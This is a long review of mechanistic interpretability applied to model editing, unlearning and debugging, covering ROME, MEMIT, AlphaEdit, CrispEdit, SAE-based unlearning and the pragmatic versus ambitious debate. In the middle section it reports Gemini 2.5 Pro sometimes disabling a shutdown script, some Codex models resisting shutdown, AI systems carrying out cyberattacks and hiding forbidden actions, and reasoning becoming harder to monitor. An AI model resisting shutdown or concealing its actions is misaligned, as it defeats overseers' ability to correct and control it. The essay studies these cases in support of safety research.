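# Using mechanistic interpretability for practical tasks: model editing, unlearning and debugging

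## The call for practical uses and fair comparisons

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, by examining its weights and activations. The weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, while the activations are numbers the network computes afresh for each input. Anyone who has the model can print out both, but the numbers are unlabelled, so a printout doesn't show which of them carry a fact or a mistake. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's purpose as reaching "concrete scientific and engineering goals". Much of the recent argument is about the engineering goals, and whether knowledge of a model's internals lets people repair, control or check it better than simpler methods would.

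### The basic tools

Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text by passing it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the activation for "France" at a middle layer might contain 4,000 numbers. Researchers treat this activation as a vector x in a 4,000-dimensional space, and most of their tools are based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

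Localisation means finding which parts of a network carry a given fact or behaviour. A researcher might run the France prompt but replace the activation for "France" at one layer with the one the model computed for "Italy". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, information about the country was passing through that point. Ablation is a blunter test, where the researcher switches off a component or direction and sees what fails. To ablate a direction r of length one, the researcher subtracts the component of the activation x along r, leaving x − (x·r)r.

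A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions and the f's are their strengths on this particular input. There are usually many more directions than x has dimensions, but nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. Training balances the error of the approximation against the number of directions in use. Each direction is called a feature, and it often matches a concept a person can name. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind essay published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, gives an example. Researchers using SAEs to study why models invent facts found features that seemed to be active only on people and things the model knew something about. Strengthening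 these features could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled data. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have chosen. Given a thousand polite and a thousand rude messages, for example, they fit a vector w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive when x is the activation vector for a rude message. A steering vector is used to change a model's behaviour rather than to detect a property. The simplest method takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a polite and a rude version of the same request, and subtracts the polite prompt's activations from the rude one's to get v. Adding a positive multiple of v to the activations while the model runs should then make its answers ruder.

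### What the workshops asked for

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In their call for papers (ICML, 2024), the organisers acknowledged criticism of the field's "focus on cherry-picked, toy tasks". They asked whether researchers could check their understanding by using it on a real task, such as reducing sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They particularly wanted cases where mechanistic interpretability wins a "fair fight" against strong baselines such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

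The call also covered model editing, in which researchers directly alter a trained model to change one fact or behaviour. The best-known example is ROME, a 2022 method for rewriting single facts. An edit that makes the intended change can still make the model worse. The organisers cited four later papers as evidence that editing and pruning (removing parts of a network) often have unintended side effects, especially on larger models.

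The 2024 workshop was only partly about practical uses. Real-world tasks were one of eleven suggested topics for discussion, most of which concerned methods and basic science, and none of the five prize-winning papers had a practical use in its title. The organisers also treated some interpretability methods as baselines from outside the field, which affects how later results should be read. Their examples included linear probes and representation engineering, a family of methods that finds and manipulates concept directions in activations. Both are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, whereas black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. If a probe beats an SAE, a simpler analysis has outperformed a more elaborate one, but looking inside the model may still have been worthwhile, which is not the case if a prompt beats both.

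The second workshop took place at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego on 7 December 2025. In the July newsletter of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the organisers invited any paper that improves our ability to understand networks through their internal states, and in August they added that they took "an expansive view" of what could further the field. On the front page of NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), they named practical motives, including reliability and the detection of deceptive behaviour. None of these announcements mentions baselines, and they are not evidence that the workshops were becoming more applied.

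The call for the third workshop, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, was again broad. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited applications and evaluations alongside new methods, tools and theory. The programme had a narrower focus. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that they had designed it to foster debate between the field's "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". They were planning for a large audience because the San Diego meeting had drawn more than 600 people.

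### What makes a comparison fair

The 2024 organisers did not define a fair comparison, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues have since offered a usable standard in their 2026 position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability research actionable if it yields insights about a model that guide decisions outside interpretability. They criticise researchers for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other. The paper grew partly out of a separate ICML workshop on actionable interpretability in 2025. Even at that workshop, 21.8% of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

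Their checklist covers whether a method beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, still works when the setting varies, and has its intended effect without degrading other abilities. It also includes using large models and non-synthetic data. For comparisons between two methods, it makes sense to add that both get the same data and model access, and that the researchers tune the baseline as hard as their own method.

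Comparisons most easily go wrong when methods get unequal data. If researchers use 5,000 labelled examples to pick out the right SAE features, the competing fine-tuning run should get those 5,000 examples too. The right baseline also depends on access. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, so beating prompting alone doesn't show that a white-box method is their best option. Tuning effort matters too, because a researcher who tries fifty features and one prompt has mostly measured the benefit of trying fifty things. As an example of a useful comparison, Orgad and colleagues ask whether steering with SAEs improves a model's refusals more than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA adapter would (LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a few added weights).

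Side effects must be measured separately, because a test of the target behaviour will not reveal them. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, changing that neuron should alter the tone but not the facts, and scores on unrelated benchmarks should stay the same. The test inputs must also be new, because an intervention that works only on the sentences used to find it may depend on their wording. Orgad and colleagues would also repeat the test with other random seeds, architectures and model sizes.

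A method could meet this standard of usefulness even if the explanation behind it were wrong, so Orgad and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate criterion. To meet it, intervening on the parts researchers have identified should produce the predicted change. Orgad and colleagues don't want every paper to have to meet the full standard at once. Their examples of work with no specific application include a 2021 analysis by Mor Geva and colleagues, which described certain layers of a language model as a memory of keys and values. Later researchers built fact-editing methods on that description. The disagreement between the pragmatic and ambitious camps is roughly about how many such papers a field should fund while it waits for one that proves useful.

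### The pragmatic and ambitious positions

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In the December 2025 essay, Nanda and colleagues explained why they had stopped. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. SAEs left an approximation error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers ablate one component of a network, others compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth explaining in its own right, such as recognising that they were being tested.

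The team now starts with what it calls a North Star, a stepping-stone towards making advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should track progress towards the North Star. If the North Star is detecting hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to train a hidden goal into a current model and see whether researchers who do not know the goal can find it. The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It uses more complex methods only when those fail.

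An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this approach. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it was warned that it would shut down before it had finished them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. They did not need to examine the model's internals. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

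The team's main cautionary example is its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by the trade-off between approximation error and sparsity, which SAE training itself balances. In hindsight, the researchers could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low it had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detection and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model), where the results were often poor. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they cut back their research on them.

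Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each run yields a little information, and the picture that builds up can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

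Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test whether a circuit, a small set of components thought to carry out a behaviour, is sufficient by ablating everything outside it. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (the components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. These circuits are much simpler, but the team found them by training new models designed to be easy to interpret, so the result does not show that existing models can be explained as simply. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of.

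A commenter under Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible, because a capable AI absorbs more of the world's detail than any human could hold in mind. Another commenter's argument may support the ambitious side better than the debugger argument does. Pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal and act on it, and the harder developers optimise against that signal, the more they encourage models whose problems don't trigger it. A deeper understanding might survive that pressure, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

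Proxy tasks have a related weakness, which the Google DeepMind team concedes. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people optimise too hard stops tracking what they cared about. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models whose written reasoning contains an open admission such as "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxies, test them on different kinds of data, and use the North Star to decide when to adjust or replace one. This is sensible advice, but that decision still takes judgement, because the North Star usually concerns future models that nobody can test yet. Ambitious researchers are in a similar position. Gao also expects to find flaws in the circuit metrics, and to replace the metrics as flaws appear.

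Both camps rely on imperfect measures but disagree about which to trust. Nanda and colleagues want to judge reverse-engineering as they judge other research, by how much it helps with tasks. They also want results within about ten years, and give extra weight to the next two to five in case powerful AI arrives early. Someone who expects it to arrive later has more reason to side with Gao. The two sides disagree less about what to do than the titles suggest, since Nanda's team at DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask anyone to abandon it.

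Anthropic had long been the most prominent group pursuing the foundational approach. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described its research as laying a foundation, mostly by studying superposition, in which networks seem to pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions. Over the year to December 2026, its interpretability team moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic science.

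Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind were reacting largely to slow progress on the old goal, whereas Lindsey stresses a growing need for interpretability. Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Reading the chain of thought was also becoming a less reliable way to find out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers had solved the shutdown puzzle in Gemini 2.5 Pro by carefully reading the model's written reasoning. If models write down less of what drives their behavior, reading the chain of thought will become a weaker baseline, and it may be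 worth rerunning some of the comparisons that white-box methods lost in 2025.

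## Editing facts in a model's weights

Model editing has been through several rounds of the comparisons that the 2024 workshop asked for. The goal is to correct a single wrong or outdated fact in a model when retraining would cost too much. The edit should hold however a user words the question, and it should leave everything else unchanged. The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on the new fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) was designed to improve on fine-tuning by finding where the model stores the fact and rewriting it there.

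### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". On the last run, they add the noise again but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one word. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the answer.

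Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. They had expected strong effects in the final layers, just before the answer, but not in the middle layers at the subject's name. In a prompt about the Space Needle, for example, the model processes "Needle" before it has read the part that asks about a location.

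Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each word separately. Restoring MLP outputs on the last fragment of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

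### The rank-one update

Inside an MLP, one matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming activation into a vector k. A second matrix W turns k into the output, v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts, in which the key k identifies a subject and the value v holds information about that subject. To change a fact, they need the subject's key k*, a new value v* and a small change to W.

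They get k* by running the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the keys. To get v*, they search for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that point. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the building doesn't turn into something else. The new matrix is then

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

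The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the term added to W is a matrix. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys for other text, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia. C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from heavily used directions. L is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that W′k* equals v* exactly. The update has rank one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row.

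A two-dimensional example shows how side effects arise. Let C be the identity matrix, W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 3). The old value is Wk* = (2, 0), so the gap is (−2, 3). The denominator is 1, so L is also (−2, 3), and the update adds [[−2, 0], [3, 0]]. The new matrix is

W′ = [[0, 0], [3, 1]]

The edited matrix sends k* to (0, 3), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k* and still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which gave (1.2, 0.8) before the edit, now gives (0, 2.6), because it overlaps with k* by 0.6 and so receives 0.6 of the change. If k* stands for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another Seattle landmark, editing the Space Needle's location has also partly changed the other landmark's.

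### From one fact to ten thousand

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of them, but fine-tuning a single layer succeeded on 99.6%. The dataset was also poor at detecting damage to other facts, because it tested each edit against a random unrelated fact, and damage is most likely on similar subjects. The team therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay the same. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

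On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. The edited model answered correctly on 75.4% of neighbours (prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not affect), compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning also succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts, but the model then answered correctly on only 40.4% of neighbours. Limiting the size of the weight changes during fine-tuning raised that figure to 70.3%, but the edit then succeeded on only 48.7% of paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

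ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was falling by the 32nd edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT spreads the edits over all six. For each fact, it computes the activation that layer 8 would need to produce the new answer. It changes layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference from the current activation, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

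Within each layer, MEMIT no longer insists that every new key gives exactly its new value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R contains the differences between the target values and the current ones. C₀ represents the old keys, and multiplying it by a larger constant protects them more.

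With 10,000 zsRE facts, MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of edits, against 69.6% for fine-tuning and 21.0% for ROME. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the edited prompts and MEMIT 98.9%, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text. These were strong results for a method that grew out of localisation, though the fine-tuning baseline later turned out to be weaker than it needed to be.

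### Did localisation help?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noticed that ROME and MEMIT edits worked even though causal tracing often placed the facts outside the edited layers. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, then edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strongest.

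Tracing strength did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But the link stayed weak when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases and neighbours, switched datasets, used GPT-2 XL, or replaced ROME with fine-tuning.

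They also tried tasks that might depend more on location, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they copied the tracing set-up by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, a task with little practical use.

The experiment refutes the assumption that the best layer to edit a fact is the one where tracing finds it, but it does not show that tracing is wrong about where information travels during recall. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what another supplies. They also credit tracing with a coarser insight, because it drew attention to the last fragment of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other words.

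Later evidence from fine-tuning supports this. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 facts, updating one of 160 locations at a time, across every layer and several kinds of component. The model learned the facts almost perfectly at nearly all of these locations. Location had more effect on how well an edit carried over to paraphrases and how much general ability the model kept. The team chose which layers to edit by testing them.

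### Side effects and realistic tests

An edit changes an association in one direction. ROME ties the new value to the subject's key, so after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a question that begins with Seattle uses a different key and can still produce "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues acknowledged that changing both directions takes two edits. An edit also doesn't change separately stored associations that depend on the edited fact, such as the one between the Space Needle and the United States. The model will be consistent only if it infers the country from the new city when it answers.

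Repeated edits do more damage than single ones. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied edits to GPT-J one after another in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's recall of neighbouring facts got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. The model also lost earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

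The usual tests overstated how well editing worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. The success rate was about 96% by the standard measure. When Llama-2-7b-chat wrote its own answers and another model marked them, the success rate averaged 38.5% across six editing methods.

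Two features of the standard test inflated the scores most. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it predicts each new one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it got the first name wrong. The other is that the test cuts off the model's output where the correct answer would end, so it misses any errors after that point. One edited model, asked about April Fools' Day, gave the right answer, "April 1st", but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". The cut-off mattered more in tests on Llama-3-8b with no instructions before the question. Removing teacher forcing alone lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, whereas letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%.

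Two methods that add a separate memory to the model lowered the 38.5% average. ROME was still competitive for a single edit, scoring 58.5% against 61.1% for a fine-tuning method called FT-M, and it led 69.1% to 56.0% on Llama-3-8b. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME scored 0.1% on each of the three models tested. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but it had wiped out most of the models' answers to unrelated questions, so neither method would have been usable.

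### Protecting what the model already knows

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce the side effects of editing. It collects keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and builds a projection matrix P that keeps only the directions those keys hardly use. It then adds ΔP to the weights W instead of the original update Δ. Since ΔPK₀ is zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ equals WK₀, and the protected keys give the same values as before. A further term penalizes new edits that disturb earlier ones.

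In the two-dimensional example, suppose the key to protect is (0.6, 0.8). The only direction with no overlap is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out AlphaEdit's regularisation term, an exact edit confined to that direction gives

W′ = [[0, 1.5], [3, −1.25]]

This maps k* to (0, 3) and still maps the protected key to (1.2, 0.8). But the key (0, 1), which the original edit did not affect, now gives (1.5, −1.25). Protecting that key too would leave no direction free for the edit. Real models have thousands of directions, so they have much more room, though still a finite amount. The protection is also approximate in practice, because few directions are completely unused and Fang and colleagues have to set a cut-off for which ones to treat as unused.

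After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them, against 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that result, then kept editing. By 5,000 edits, success had fallen to 48% or 49% on all four models they tested, which is about chance because the test only checks which of two answers is more likely. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits. A bug in the published code explained some of this, but the problem remained after a fix, and they couldn't tell whether the editing itself caused it.

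CrispEdit protects the model's performance instead of its stored values. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, start with a sample of ordinary text and estimate how sharply the model's error on it would rise if the weights moved in each direction. They then fine-tune on the new facts, but remove from every training step the part that points in a sensitive direction. In symbols, they look for weights θ that fit the edits while keeping

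(θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀) ≤ ε

where θ₀ is the original weights, G measures the sensitivity and ε is a small tolerance. This allows more freedom than AlphaEdit. A change that leaves a layer's outputs alone cannot affect the error, but many changes to the outputs don't affect it either. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, every direction AlphaEdit permits is also available to their method. G would be far too large to store for a language model, so they approximate each layer's part of it by combining two much smaller matrices.

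### Against well-tuned fine-tuning

Yang, Tang and colleagues found that earlier researchers on model editing had fine-tuned on each fact until the model memorised it, then never returned to it, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning cycles through the whole set several times. Making only this change, with 1,000 zsRE facts on LLaMA-3-8B, raised FT-M's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of a low-rank method from 3.8% to 90.5%. Larger batches then reduced the damage to general ability. For facts that arrive one by one, the team suggests adding each to the set and fine-tuning again on the whole set. Their method, LocFT-BF, does this kind of training at one location chosen for each model. They report that it beat the best specialised editors by an average of 33.72% in success rate and remained effective through 100,000 edits.

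Ikram and colleagues compared it with AlphaEdit and their own method on 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with the model generating its own answers. The first number in each pair is the percentage of edits that worked when the prompt included question-answering instructions, and the second is the percentage that worked when the prompt was only the question. The last column gives the range of scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The unedited model scored 73.5% on GSM8K.

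| Method | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit | GSM8K after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 48.1 | 74.9 / 50.5 | 72.9 / 73.9 | 37.5–58.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 / 25.2 | 61.1 / 10.9 | 50.4 / 16.7 | 73.5–75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 / 57.4 | 79.4 / 38.4 | 77.0 / 28.4 | 74.0–76.5 |
| CrispEdit, edits in sequence | 71.1 / 72.8 | 66.5 / 39.1 | 66.7 / 40.8 | 73.0–74.0 |

AlphaEdit was at least as good as LocFT-BF at inserting facts, and far better when the prompt was just the question. But the model lost a large part of its mathematical ability, which fine-tuning left intact. CrispEdit caused little damage and did best when the prompt included instructions, although AlphaEdit led on two of the three datasets without them. The last row is the fairest comparison with AlphaEdit because both methods receive their edits in sequence. There, CrispEdit's advantage is mostly that it preserves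 more of the model's existing abilities. CrispEdit is also much faster. Its standard version took about four minutes on zsRE, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

Ikram and colleagues, who were testing their own method, CrispEdit, found that LocFT-BF's performance dropped sharply at 10,000 edits. That is hard to reconcile with the 100,000 edits reported by Yang and colleagues, who developed LocFT-BF. Even so, both teams moved away from ROME's original idea. CrispEdit changes the same kind of matrix as ROME, but it does not trace individual facts or compute a key for each subject. Like AlphaEdit, it uses a model's internals to limit side effects, which has held up better than using them to find the fact.

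Neither the *Mirage* tests nor the CrispEdit comparison includes the simplest alternative, which is to put the new fact in the prompt. Yang and colleagues deliberately left such methods out, though they conceded that these might do better on question answering. Someone who has a handful of corrections and controls the prompt has little reason to edit the weights. The case for editing is stronger when there are thousands of corrections, or when other people will run the model with their own prompts.

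## Removing dangerous knowledge and misleading cues

Model editing replaces an old answer with a new one. Sometimes researchers only want to remove something, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous biology or a classifier's reliance on gender when it guesses a person's job. In both cases, they look for the internal parts tied to the unwanted knowledge or cue, disable them, and check that everything else still works. Removing knowledge, or unlearning, is harder to test than an edit because a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information.

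### Pushing features below zero

If an SAE feature is active on text about dangerous biology and on little else, switching it off might remove that knowledge without harming the model's other knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Google models, Gemma-2b-it and Gemma-2-2b-it. They ran an SAE on bioweapons-related text and on Wikipedia text, and discarded features that were active on too much of the Wikipedia text (more than 1%, for example). They then ranked the remaining features by how often they were active on the bioweapons text and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

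Ablating a feature, which sets its strength f to zero, had almost no effect. Farrell and colleagues had to set f to a negative value, −c, wherever the feature was active, and they left other activations unchanged. This changes the feature's term in the SAE's sum from fd to −cd, so the activation moves by −(f + c)d. If f is 5 and c is 20, ablation subtracts 5d from the activation, whereas the negative setting subtracts 25d.

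The researchers tested Gemma-2b-it on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make bioweapons. The model got 44% right, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the 172 questions it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. One of these, about antibiotic resistance in bats, activated a feature for natural selection and adaptation. Setting the feature to zero left the probability of the right answer above 99%. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer a probability above 99%, while barely changing its predictions on ordinary web text. With this negative value, the model answered the question incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings.

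Removing many topics at once had more side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared their SAE method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a few layers to distort the model's activations on dangerous text while preserving them on ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2b-it, the two methods lowered WMDP-Bio scores by similar amounts. The SAE method raised the model's error on web text less than RMU did, but it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention would have to change a lot for the approach to succeed.

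To check whether the features' directions mattered, they also used the chosen features to detect dangerous text but pushed the activation along the directions of random features. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2b-it. On Gemma-2b-it it worked about as well, which suggests that the SAE worked partly by detecting dangerous text and triggering a general disruption. RMU may be disruptive too, since the Gemma-2b-it model it produced chose option A on 62% of questions. Because the SAE method doesn't change the weights, anyone who has them can run the model without the SAE.

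### Where the model looks a fact up

A relearning test helps distinguish knowledge that has been removed from knowledge that has only been suppressed. Researchers briefly train the altered model on related material that leaves out the answers to the test questions, then ask the questions again. If the model can now answer them, it probably still had the knowledge.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to compare ways of choosing which parts of a model to change. Like Meng and colleagues, they separate the stage that looks up a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, from the later stage that extracts it for the answer. They found that causal tracing, which scores components by their effect on the final answer, tends to select components in the extraction stage. Retraining those components can block one way of getting the answer but leave the sport in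 the activations, so a differently worded question may still elicit it.

To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model. They did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

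When the team changed the question to multiple choice, only the lookup edits still worked meaningfully well, beating the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. The team then retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models with lookup edits recovered about 20% of the forgotten information, compared with as much as 63% for models with edits guided by causal tracing. Probes showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the causal-tracing edits, which probably explains the difference.

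This fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but suggests that a different kind of localisation can help. The relearning result is narrow, though, because it comes from one task with three possible answers, and the model had learned replacement answers, not just lost the old ones. On CounterFact, facts did not come back under any of the methods. When the team changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, relearning was too easy to be informative, because a model retrained on half the basketball players could generalise to the rest.

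### Erasing a concept from the weights

PISCES combines SAE features with permanent changes to the weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, designed it to remove whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or guns. It relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The a's depend on the input, but the v's are rows of a weight matrix. Applying an SAE trained on MLP outputs to each v can therefore show which concepts that row contributes.

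PISCES first finds the concept's features. It checks which words each feature direction makes more or less likely, and selects features whose words mostly belong to the concept. For Harry Potter, these might include "Hogwarts" and "wand". A person then checks the selection. Next, PISCES picks the rows where one of these features exceeds a set fraction of its highest value in any row. Editing every row would do more harm, because the SAE's approximation adds a small error to each edited row. Finally, PISCES sets the chosen features to negative values in the picked rows, rebuilds those rows from the SAE's sum and writes them back into the model.

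Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from two models and tried 100 settings for each method. Besides RMU and MEMIT, they tested ELM, which trains a small add-on to the weights. All figures below are percentages of the original model's accuracy. A good method scores low on the erased concept, both before and after relearning, and high on similar topics.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Similar topics | After relearning | Llama-3.1-8B: concept | Similar topics | After relearning |
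|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

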